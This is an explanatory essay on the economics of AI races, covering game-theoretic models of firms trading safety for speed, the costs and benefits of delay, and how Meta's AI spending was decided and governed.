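The pattern resembles what happened in AI around 2022. Google had a head start with transformers but had released no comparable chatbot before ChatGPT set off a surge of spending by all the large firms. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, told a Stanford audience that he would have preferred to build AGI in a research facility like CERN, perhaps ten years later, but that chatbots made the technology commercial and changed the dynamic (McDowell, 2026). Strategic delay isn't the only explanation, though. ChatGPT also showed how many people wanted such a product, whereas the firms in Weeds' model already know what the patent is worth.

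### What Meta and Apple did when they were behind

Meta had its own unusual alternative to large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist for about twelve years, argued that these models were a dead end. He favoured "world models", which Smith (2025) describes in *Fortune* as systems that understand physics and keep a persistent memory. LeCun's design for them, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what is missing from a scene instead of every detail.

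A laggard in Cabral's model might have put much of its budget into JEPA. In 2025 Meta instead put LeCun's research group and its product and data-centre teams under Alexandr Wang, according to Tom's Hardware. The Decoder reports that Meta had shifted its focus to large language models and to more closed, product-driven work. LeCun left at the end of the year. Meta was on course to roughly double its capital expenditure in 2026, and in October it launched its Wonder models, which it called its most capable (Euronews' *What to know about Meta’s new ‘Wonder’ AI models*, 2026).

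LeCun took the different path outside Meta. His start-up, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion for research on world models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). That is less than 1% of what Meta expects to spend on long-lived assets in 2026. Tech Times reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 proved a result in favour of JEPA's approach, but also found that current models were still brittle. In July, LeCun was still calling language models a dead end, as Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

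It is unclear how much work on JEPA continues at Meta. According to The Decoder, LeCun said that Meta would be a partner in his venture, which might let it benefit cheaply if world models succeed. But Meta's own research is moving away from world models. Dawn Song, whom Meta appointed in June 2026 to lead AI research, described the next frontier as AI agents that are "economically valuable" (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*). Most of Meta's rivals are working on agents too.

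Apple was further behind and chose a cheaper form of copying, licensing Google's Gemini. That meant giving up the chance to overtake Google in models, but it protected Apple from falling much further behind, as staying on A does for the laggard in the worked example.

So neither firm made a large bet on a different method. Two cases can't refute the models, in which a laggard may copy the leader if the alternatives are bad enough. Meta's managers may have put JEPA's chances of succeeding in time below the 25% in the example. But their choice is weak evidence that falling behind leads a large firm to take more risk.

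### How alike are the leading laboratories?

The leading laboratories keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders rely heavily on what executives say. Hassabis's remarks suggest that the laboratories largely agree about what to do next. In his Stanford talk he said that researchers could see what today's systems still lacked and that "all of us, the leading labs are working on that". In May 2026 he told Axios that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner, a prediction that reflected growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical approach (Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, 2026).

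Google DeepMind's research appears to be more varied than most. In a late 2025 podcast, which Versolexis transcribed, Hassabis said that about half of its effort went on scaling, meaning larger models and more computing, and half on innovation. He expected AGI to need both. He said the returns from scaling were diminishing but still well worth the cost. He named the ability to keep learning after training and to perform consistently across tasks among the abilities still missing.

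DeepMind also works on world models. Its Genie system generates interactive simulated worlds, and its SIMA agents learn to act inside them. Google therefore seems less committed to a single method, but SIMA uses Gemini to understand instructions, so the two lines of research are far from independent. Improvements to Gemini, or lasting problems with it, would affect both.

The even split is also rough. Hassabis didn't say whether "effort" meant people, money or computing, and a new way of training Gemini would presumably count as innovation even though it is part of the same bet. He has a commercial reason to stress new ideas, too. In an April 2026 interview he said laboratories that can invent new algorithms would gain a bigger advantage over the next few years, and he credited Google's research groups with about 90% of the breakthroughs behind modern AI (Versolexis).

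The laboratories therefore seem to share a main method, though they differ in many details and side projects. As with the fifty projects that share an assumption, an investor who owns shares in several of these firms is then less diversified than one would expect from the number of companies.

### Why copying the leader can still make sense

Cabral's model fixes each firm's research budget, so a laggard can catch up only by choosing a different path. Real firms can also spend more. Meta, for example, bought more chips and hired researchers away from its rivals. Such spending raises the cost of the race for everyone. Dasgupta and Maskin find that rivals in a winner-takes-all contest spend more than is good for society, because each is trying to win a prize that somebody will win anyway.

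Firms on the same path are also less likely to succeed or fail together than in the worked case. Cabral's example is a search for a superconductor, in which a material either works or doesn't, whoever tests it. In AI, two laboratories can use similar methods and get very different results. Google was behind OpenAI in chatbots in 2022, stayed with transformers, and by 2026 had a model good enough for Apple to license.

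This could reverse the laggard's choice. If the two firms' results on A were independent, the laggard's position in the example would be worth $25 billion on A and $23 billion on B. It would do better on A if the correlation between their results was below 0.4. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI laboratories, but Google's recovery suggests that it is well below 1.

With more than two firms competing, research bets should vary more than the two-firm models imply. Cabral compares the two-firm case to match racing in sailing, where the leading boat copies every move of the one behind. With several boats, the leader can't copy them all, and the best strategy is much harder to work out.

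In the one-off contest for $100 billion, if two firms are on path A, one will switch to path B only if B has at least a one-in-three chance of success. With six firms on A, a one-in-seven chance is enough. Each of the six expects only $8.3 billion, because A has an even chance of success and they would split the prize. A firm that switched to B alone would win the whole prize if B succeeded and A failed. If the largest firms still choose the same method, they may think the alternatives have less than a one-in-seven chance, or they may not expect to keep the prize.

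Imitation gives lagging firms good reason to doubt that a different bet would help them. If the leader could immediately copy half of the laggard's successes on B, the laggard in the worked case would gain nothing by choosing B over A. Sometimes rivals can copy a success just from hearing that it happened. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor which estimates that, by the end of 1947, perhaps twenty-five organisations could have built one just from knowing it was possible. AI laboratories probably can't copy each other that easily, but in late 2025 the best open-weight models were only about three months behind the leading models.

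Fast imitation also gives a large firm less reason to do unusual research itself, because the firm can wait for someone else to try it. In September 2026, World Labs (2026), a two-year-old start-up that builds world models, agreed to join the chip company AMD, where its co-founder Fei-Fei Li will become chief scientist. A firm such as Meta can let start-ups try a different approach and then try to buy one that succeeds, but by then the price may be much higher or a rival may already own it.

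## Who bears the danger if the technology itself does harm?

The losses discussed so far fall mainly on the firms, their investors and their lenders. If an AI system helps somebody build a biological weapon, or escapes its makers' control, most of the harm will fall on people who had no say in the bet. A project can therefore be profitable for the firm on average and still leave society as a whole worse off.

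Economists have built several models of AI races in which going faster makes a disaster more likely. In most of them, competing firms accept more danger than they would choose if they could decide together. How much more they accept depends on the chance of disaster, which nobody knows, and on whether a firm's rivals would act differently if it held back.

### Why a firm's loss has a limit

Limited liability caps shareholders' losses at the value of their shares, however much damage the firm does. Suppose a firm worth $2 trillion is considering an AI system that would earn it $500 billion and give its customers another $1 trillion in benefits. The system might instead cause a disaster that bankrupts the firm and costs everyone, including its owners, a total of $50 trillion.

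If p is the chance of disaster and amounts are in billions of dollars, the firm gains on average when (1 − p) × 500 is greater than p × 2,000, which is true when p is below 20%. Everyone together gains on average only when (1 − p) × 1,500 is greater than p × 50,000, which requires p to be below 2.9%. If p is between 2.9% and 20%, the firm therefore gains on average from a bet that leaves everyone together worse off. At 10%, the firm's expected gain is $250 billion, while the expected loss for everyone together is $3.65 trillion.

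A weaker firm has less to lose, so it has less reason to be careful. If the firm were worth only $200 billion, it would gain on average from taking the risk as long as the chance of disaster was below 71%. A firm whose company-scale bet is going badly could therefore become more willing to risk other people's safety.

A large enough disaster would also harm executives and shareholders, which gives them a personal reason for caution. But each would bear a tiny share of the total harm and receive a much larger share of the profit.

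Smaller accidents often hurt the firm that causes them. Losing its California permits cost Cruise far more than compensation for one injured pedestrian. A firm that can lose its customers or licence over a single accident has a strong commercial reason to prevent one. That reason is weaker if nobody can trace the harm to the firm, and it stops growing once the harm exceeds what the firm is worth.

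Rivals can suffer too. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American regulators tightened the rules for every reactor operator, even those that had done nothing wrong. Economists call harm that falls on others an externality. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard externality is the part of the danger from a firm's work that falls on others and that the firm leaves out of its calculation. In the example, the firm's owners would bear $2 trillion of the $50 trillion loss, so the firm leaves out 96% of the harm.

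### How far would two racing firms go?

Most later work on AI races builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and the less safety it has kept, the more likely a disaster becomes. Adding teams to the model, or letting teams learn how capable their rivals are, can increase the danger. But each team chooses only once, so no team can slow down and see whether the others follow.

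*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe each other over time. Each firm advances its technology at a steady speed until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While the leading firm is still advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

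A firm in this model keeps advancing as long as the percentage gain in its profit exceeds the hazard, or chance of disaster. Suppose one more month of progress would raise a firm's profit by 2% for good, with a 1% chance of disaster. Its expected profit becomes 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01 times what it was, so it continues. If the gain were only 0.5%, it would stop. The rule assumes that the firm loses everything in a disaster, but it doesn't include the harm to people outside the two firms.

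When each firm can immediately see whether the other has stopped, development ends between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting point. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and believed the rival was about to stop. Neither firm goes past the upper limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too.

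Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which two firms sell the same product and better technology reduces the firms' costs. The hazard is constant at 0.5 per unit of time. They put the lower limit at 0.511 units of progress and the upper limit at 0.588. The other figures in this table follow from their formulas.

| | Lower limit, one firm advances | Upper limit, both advance |
|---|---|---|
| Progress before stopping | 0.511 | 0.588 |
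| Chance of disaster along the way | 22.5% | 25.5% |
| Change in an advancing firm's profit if there is no disaster | +44% | +23% |
| Change in its expected profit, counting the chance of disaster | +12% | −8% |

In this example, even a firm with no rival would accept a 22.5% chance of disaster, and competition adds only three percentage points. But competition makes the gamble a bad one for the firms, because each could expect to earn more if neither had started. Each still wants to advance if the other stays where it is. The example assumes a high hazard, so its percentages can't be used to estimate the danger of real AI. It does show that a firm can fully account for its own ruin and still take a risk that few outsiders would accept.

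### What if firms can't see or trust each other?

Some heads of AI companies describe their position in similar terms. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

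Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens when a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. In that case, a firm that stops first falls behind while its rival carries on, and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, both firms can rationally keep going until disaster strikes.

In their worked case, disaster arrives after one period on average, and each firm would rather stop at once if the other did too. The firms can end up racing to disaster only if news that one has stopped takes more than 15 periods on average to reach the other. So if the firms trust each other completely, one will be willing to stop first even if the other would be quite slow to detect it.

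Low trust is a bigger problem. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be reckless and never stop, and that news takes two periods on average. By the paper's formulas, if each firm sees less than about a 9% chance that its rival is reasonable, both always race until disaster. Between 9% and 17%, they might stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 17%, they could still stop at once, and endless racing becomes less likely. At 50%, two reasonable firms would race forever at most about 4% of the time.

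These thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in this case that a firm has little to lose by trusting its rival. If the hazard were 0.6 per period instead of 1, the race could end only if a firm thought its rival was at least about 38% likely to be reasonable. Firms can therefore find it harder to cooperate to avoid a moderate danger than an extreme one.

Faster detection can also backfire when trust is low. Each firm loses less by continuing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so both may wait for the other to stop first. Detection that is fast enough solves this problem, because a firm that stops first then loses very little before its rival responds.

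All of this assumes that the danger ends when the firms stop advancing. If the systems they have already built stay dangerous, stopping doesn't remove that danger, and a firm has a reason to stop only if advancing would increase it. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms already facing a severe but constant danger might carry on, because they would have little left to protect.

### Three laboratories and a common rule

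*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on an AI race. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In it, three laboratories divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. Going slower gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also means spending longer with systems that are already dangerous.

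When the three laboratories race, each puts 50% of its computing into capability research, and they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for all three to maximise their joint payoff, they finish in 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 5.8%. That share is only 0.06% of their computing, which is close to a halt, although the amount of computing for research still grows because computing power doubles every six months in the model.

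These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of competition so that racing laboratories would settle on 50%. The model's own results are the figures for the common rule and the explanation of why the laboratories race so fast.

A laboratory that finishes later reduces the danger but gives up some of its expected payoff. At racing speed, if all three laboratories finished a month later, the total hazard over the takeoff period would fall by 8.3 percentage points. If only one slowed slightly, the hazard would fall by about 2.8 points per month of delay, because each laboratory creates a third of the danger. But that laboratory would lose 0.25% of its expected payoff per month because the money would come later, and another 2.5% because a rival would be more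 likely to win the commercial prize. These losses roughly equal the benefit of the lower hazard, so the laboratory has no reason to slow down.

A common rule changes both sides. It counts the full 8.3 points, and it removes the 2.5% loss because all three slow down together and nobody falls behind. The laboratories then keep slowing until another month would reduce the hazard by only 0.25 points. In symbols, racing laboratories stop slowing when

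V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where V is the hazard saved by a month's delay, N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. Under the common rule, they stop at V = r.

Gan uses "hazard externality" more narrowly than usual, to mean the danger that one laboratory's work creates for the other two. The gap between racing and the common rule comes partly from this externality and partly from the contest for the prize. Because each makes the other worse, the share attributed to each depends on which one the calculation removes first, so the table also gives the average of the two results.

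| | 75% scenario | 25% scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe when racing | 75% | 25% |
| Chance under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share of the gap, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Contest's share, average | 65% | 44% |
| Hazard externality's share, average | 35% | 56% |

If the danger is very high, laboratories go so fast mainly because of the contest. At the lower level of danger, the hazard externality explains slightly more than half of the gap. Reducing the commercial reward for being first would therefore help at both levels, but it would leave more of the problem unsolved at the lower one.

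A less drastic rule would achieve less. If the laboratories could delay by at most 12 months, the best common rule would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. Requiring each laboratory to use 25% of its computing for safety instead of 5% would reduce it only to 53.6%, partly because the laboratories would respond by racing harder. Combining this requirement with a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4.1%. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in this model it wouldn't slow the race.

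Open publication would probably remove only part of the pressure to race. If laboratories shared every research finding immediately, they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would have to consider the danger to the whole group. But companies publish late and keep a lot to themselves, and foreign rivals would read the findings too.

Even the common rule leaves out most of the people at risk. It maximises the laboratories' expected earnings, and delay reduces those because the laboratories earn nothing until they finish. Everyone else already has lives and property that a catastrophe could destroy but a delay would not. Counting those losses would favour going slower still, although counting the benefits of AI to its users, which the rule also leaves out, would favour going faster.

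### When holding back offers no protection

A firm that waits can usually learn more before committing its money and avoid the loss if a rival's attempt goes wrong. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) considers what happens when everyone shares the loss, so that waiting no longer protects the firm from it.

Two players each decide whether to be the first to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I, and the system is worth V if it is safe, which has probability q. If it is unsafe, each player loses D, whoever deployed it. In the simplest version, the player who comes second gets nothing from a success. The expected payoffs are:

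- **First:** qV − (1 − q)D − I
- **Second:** −(1 − q)D

A disaster costs both players the same, so it doesn't affect whether a player prefers coming first to coming second. A player prefers to be first whenever the system's value multiplied by the chance that it is safe (qV) exceeds the cost of deploying it (I). With a deployment cost of $100 billion, a 90% chance of safety and a $10 trillion loss for each player in a disaster, that is true whenever the system is worth more than about $111 billion. But deploying it has a positive expected payoff only if it is worth more than about $1,222 billion.

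Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because players deploy in it even though they expect to lose. Doubling the cost of disaster leaves the lower value unchanged and raises the upper one to about $2,333 billion. A worse disaster therefore doesn't discourage anyone from deploying and only widens the range in which deploying is a mistake.

Fudenberg and Koh found nearly the opposite, since a higher hazard makes the firms in their model stop sooner. The difference comes from what each player expects its rival to do. In Tan's comparison, coming second means that the rival has already deployed, so holding back can't prevent the disaster. If neither player deployed, both would get zero, which is better than a loss, but Tan's comparison leaves out that outcome. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can reach it because each sees when the other stops. Cancellation therefore holds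 only if players are convinced that their rival will deploy regardless, and not if they think the rival might hold back in return.

The assumption that second place is worth nothing fits firms less well than governments. Tan is writing mainly about the United States and China, and assumes that the winner would dominate the loser completely. A company that comes second can still do good business, as Google did after ChatGPT. If the follower received 40% of the system's value, players in the example would rush to deploy only if the system were worth more than $556 billion. If the two shared the value equally, neither would have a reason to rush.

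Concern about safety can make the rush worse. Suppose a firm thinks its own system has a 95% chance of being safe and its rival's only 90%. It then believes that going first would reduce everyone's risk by five percentage points, which is worth $500 billion to it if a disaster would cost it $10 trillion. That is more than the cost of deployment, so it would go first even if the system had no commercial value. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and sees the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If every firm believes it is the safest, they will all hurry, even though most of them are wrong.

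The belief can still be right for one firm, in which case dropping out would make a disaster more likely. Suppose a careful firm's system would have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and its careless rival's a 15% chance. If the careful firm competes, it has an even chance of finishing first, but the rival hurries and its own risk rises to 20%. The overall risk is then 12.5%, slightly lower than the 15% if the careful firm had dropped out. If the rival's risk rose above 25%, the careful firm would do better to leave. The firm also has to stay careful under pressure, and it has an obvious interest in concluding that it should stay in the race.

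When all the laboratories are equally careful, one that slows down alone reduces the risk, but much less than a rule for everyone would. In Gan's 75% scenario, if one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35% rather than speeding up. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. The result in this model depends on how large the prize is compared with what else the rivals stand to lose.

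### How people and AI models play a race game

Models assume that firms calculate well, and there is little direct evidence on how people behave in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment in which pairs of participants played rival companies. In each round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units.

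Each unsafe choice raised the chance that a winning player would suffer a setback and lose everything. The maximum risk, faced by a player who always chose the unsafe option, was 10% for 98 participants, 60% for 105 and 90% for 138.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. The 10% group differed from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. One figure caption describes more unsafe choices at the higher risks, while the reported effect sizes and regressions indicate fewer.

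The clearest of the other patterns the researchers found was that players copied their opponents. If both had played safe and the opponent then switched to unsafe play, the odds that the player would do the same in the next round nearly doubled. Players who had fallen behind also chose the unsafe option more often. When both players had just played safe, each step behind raised the odds of unsafe play by about a third.

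The finding about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It is statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113), and the researchers hadn't planned to test it. It also doesn't hold for players who had just chosen the unsafe option against a safe opponent. In that group, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

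Another limitation is that only winners and tied players could suffer a setback. A player who was far behind and expected to lose could therefore take risks without penalty, much as a nearly bankrupt firm can, and it might have been sensible to do so. Because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, the experiment also doesn't test the hazard externality. It gives some evidence that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, but none about how they would behave if a mistake harmed everyone.

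A month later, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, people had chosen the unsafe option 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%.

The models did not all respond the same way to being behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the instructions described the company's executive as keen on risk, it chose the unsafe option more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

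It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. They didn't run that full test on the other seven models. The results are a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for company managers in studies of AI races, and they are weak evidence of how a real AI company would behave.

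### How much delay is worth

The case for slowing down depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe, and estimates of it vary widely. The AI Futures Project's 75% is a judgement about a fast takeoff, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt has given the same figure for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. Gan takes the 25% from a 2022 forecast by the group Samotsvety of the chance that AI takes over by 2100. In surveys of AI researchers, the median answer is between 5% and 10%. Those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so their figures should be lower than Gan's, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

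Part of Gan's explanation fails at the survey figures. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the laboratories would put more than half of their computing into capability research even without a prize for being first, because impatience for profit and the hazard externality would be enough. The case for a common rule would then depend less on the contest between firms and more on how much danger each firm leaves out of its own calculation.

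Delay can also harm people outside the firms, because AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty sooner. *The AI Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, weighs these gains against the danger. In one case, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of human extinction. If people value each doubling of their income equally, they should accept these terms for about 40 years, at a total extinction risk of about one in three. If each further doubling matters less to them, they should stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4%. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would lengthen their lives, because they would then be weighing the risk of death against longer lives as well as higher incomes.

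Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the original race model, takes up that comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without it. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting if only the interests of people alive today count. In many of the cases he considers, the best plan is to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

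About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. Suppose AI would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived, and a catastrophe would kill everyone. Then, roughly, a year's delay would save lives on average if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. By this measure, delay is clearly worthwhile in both of Gan's scenarios. In the 75% scenario, the common rule adds 51 months, during which about 3% of people would die, and reduces the chance of catastrophe by 69 points. In the 25% scenario, by the paper's formula, it adds about 30 months, during which about 2% would die, and reduces the chance by 21 points.

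If the chance of catastrophe were only 2%, delaying AI by more than about two years and eight months would lead to more deaths than it could prevent. This calculation favors speed because it assumes that AI would end all deaths on its first day, which no system will do, and because it gives no weight to future people who would never live if humanity went extinct. But it also favors delay, because it ignores the many ways AI might improve people's lives without lengthening them.

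A firm choosing how fast to build has little reason to do this calculation. Its decision takes account of the patients an earlier cure would help and the people a catastrophe would kill only through what the firm can earn from the cure or lose in the catastrophe. Its preferred speed could be too fast, or too slow if the danger is small enough and the benefits to others are large enough.

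## Who inside a company decides on such a bet, and who can stop it?

In models of AI races, each firm is a single player with one view of the odds. Meta comes close to this, though most large companies don't. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls about 61% of the votes. In late 2025 he committed Meta to AI spending that he later put at $100 billion or $200 billion, before he had seen the AI models whose performance would have to justify it. Other people at Meta could warn him, bargain with him or resign, but nobody could overrule him. At Alphabet, two founders who no longer run the company jointly hold voting control, and at Microsoft no single person has it.

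### How Meta made the decision

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight language models, to a lukewarm reception. Zuckerberg began calling people for advice, among them Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies. According to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), their call lasted about 44 minutes, and Wang sent a long memo two days later. He advised Zuckerberg to rely on a small number of excellent researchers and to be willing to start from scratch.

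Zuckerberg acted on this within three months. On 30 June 2025 he put Meta's AI groups into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Wang. Wang had come to Meta as part of a $14.3 billion deal with Scale AI (Goldman, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*), and Zuckerberg's memo to staff named 11 researchers hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Goldman already saw risks in the plan, because Wang was not a computer scientist and there was no agreed definition of the superintelligence the division was supposed to build.

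In October 2025 Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that the company needed more computing than it had expected three months earlier. She said capital expenditure would grow by a "notably larger" amount in 2026 than in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* (2025). PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*, a statement by shareholders who want equal voting rights, reports that Meta's market value then fell by $214 billion.

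In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), a podcast episode with Wang, Zuckerberg said that at the end of 2025 Meta's leaders were excited about the new laboratory's progress but had not seen its models. He asked Wang whether he was sure the plan would work, and Wang replied that it was not at all clear. *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms* (Wallace, 2026) quotes Wang as saying that companies make decisions of this size "long before there's proof points". He called this the opposite of the "lean startup" method, in which a company tests a cheap version of its product before spending much.

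By Wang's account, Li took him aside many times at an executive gathering in Hawaii to tell him that the model had to work and that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Zuckerberg told Wang that she had scared him a little.

Neither Wang nor Li has said they opposed the spending. Zuckerberg at least got honest answers, which powerful founders don't always get. But Wang ran the laboratory that would use the machines, and no public account mentions anyone whose job was to argue for a smaller commitment. Meta has not described any conditions under which it would end the programme.

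This account has weaknesses. Witman calls the $100 billion or $200 billion an off-the-cuff figure, and Dina points out that investors can't check it in any filing, though it is consistent with Meta's capital expenditure forecast for 2026. The two men who made the bet also told the story themselves, on the day they launched a strong model. They might have been less open about their doubts if the model had failed.

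### What has happened since

In July 2026 Zuckerberg told staff that Meta's bets on AI agents "haven't come to fruition yet", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*. He expected benefits within three to six months and admitted that a recent reorganisation had gone less smoothly than planned (Free Press Journal's *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta's AI Plans Fell Short Of Expectations*).

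Meta didn't cut its spending plans in response. In April, Meta (2026) had forecast capital expenditure of $125 billion to $145 billion for the year. It raised the bottom of that range to $130 billion in July and to $135 billion in October. It may have had little choice by then, since it had already committed much of the money.

Soon afterwards, Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the United States (8 September) and Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model (12 October). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in about six weeks, according to *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (Global News, 2026). That is a fast start for a new product, but Meta's apps have 3.64 billion daily users, and the number of accounts doesn't show how many people will keep using Muse or what they will be worth to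 Meta.

A legal settlement and the AI programme both affected the third-quarter accounts, which makes them easy to misread. Meta (2026) reported a 37% fall in operating income, but that quarter's costs included $9.89 billion for a settlement with state attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). The last column of this table excludes that charge.

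| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Q3 2026 without the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($bn) | 51.2 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Costs and expenses ($bn) | 30.7 | 51.6 | 41.7 |
| Operating income ($bn) | 20.5 | 13.0 | 22.9 |
| Operating margin | 40% | 20% | 35% |

Without the settlement, operating income would have risen by 11%. But costs would still have grown by 36%, faster than revenue, so the margin would have narrowed to 35%. AI probably accounts for much of the growth in costs. In January, Meta (2026) forecast that infrastructure would account for most of the year's increase in expenses, though that category also covers the machines that run Facebook and Instagram.

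Free cash flow, by contrast, fell because of the building programme. It went from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion as capital expenditure rose from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion. Meta's operations brought in more cash than a year earlier, about $32.8 billion against $30 billion. The settlement probably made little difference to cash that quarter, because Meta will pay it over ten years. The AI spending will reduce profit more later, through depreciation.

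### Would success show that the decision was good?

Meta's shares rose by more than 5% in after-hours trading following the October results, Gerut reported. But even if the bet pays off, that will be weak evidence that Zuckerberg decided well, because bad bets sometimes win.

Suppose half of all companies choose their large bets carefully and win half the time, while the other half choose carelessly and win a quarter of the time. If a company wins one such bet, the chance that it was careful rises from 50% to only 67%. If it loses, the chance falls to 40%. It would take many bets to tell the two kinds of company apart, and no company makes many bets of this size.

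Whether the decision was good depends on what Meta could have known at the end of 2025. Wang's answer doesn't settle this, because "not clear" could mean a 20% or a 60% chance of success. In the earlier example where rivals share the market, a $150 billion investment needed a 37.5% chance of success to be worthwhile, so it would be a good bet at 60% but not at 20%. Meta may have had a more precise estimate and kept it private. If executives wrote down such estimates before each large commitment, directors could later check whether the plans given a 60% chance succeeded about 60% of the time.

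It is also too early to call the bet a success. The plan needed a strong model, but Meta still has to earn back the money and has no established cloud business to help. Wallace reports that Zuckerberg confirmed plans for one in the summer of 2026. He puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $50 billion to $60 billion, plus about $15 billion a year to run it, so outside customers would have to rent a lot of capacity to make much difference.

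### Why nobody can outvote Zuckerberg

Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Zuckerberg holds mostly Class B shares, so he has 60.6% of the votes with only 13.4% of the shares. He can elect every director even if all other shareholders vote against him, as Gerut (2026) points out in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*.

American shareholders don't usually vote on capital budgets, even at companies where every share has one vote. They influence spending mainly by choosing the directors who oversee it. At Meta, the directors who could reject Zuckerberg's budget owe their seats to him. Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting* lists 11 of the 12 nominees as independent, but under stock-exchange rules that mostly means they have no job or significant business tie with the company, not that they could keep their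 seats if Zuckerberg wanted them out.

Zuckerberg's own stake gives him a strong reason to avoid large losses, because a $150 billion fall in Meta's value would cost him about $20 billion. But the other shareholders would lose about $130 billion on a decision they couldn't block, and he may care about leading the industry in a way that a pension fund doesn't.

### What Meta's new shares change

In October 2026 Meta announced a new class of share, Class C, which carries no votes. Every shareholder is due to receive one for each share they own on 19 January 2027. Zuckerberg now gives up ten votes whenever he sells a Class B share, but he will be able to sell Class C shares without giving up any.

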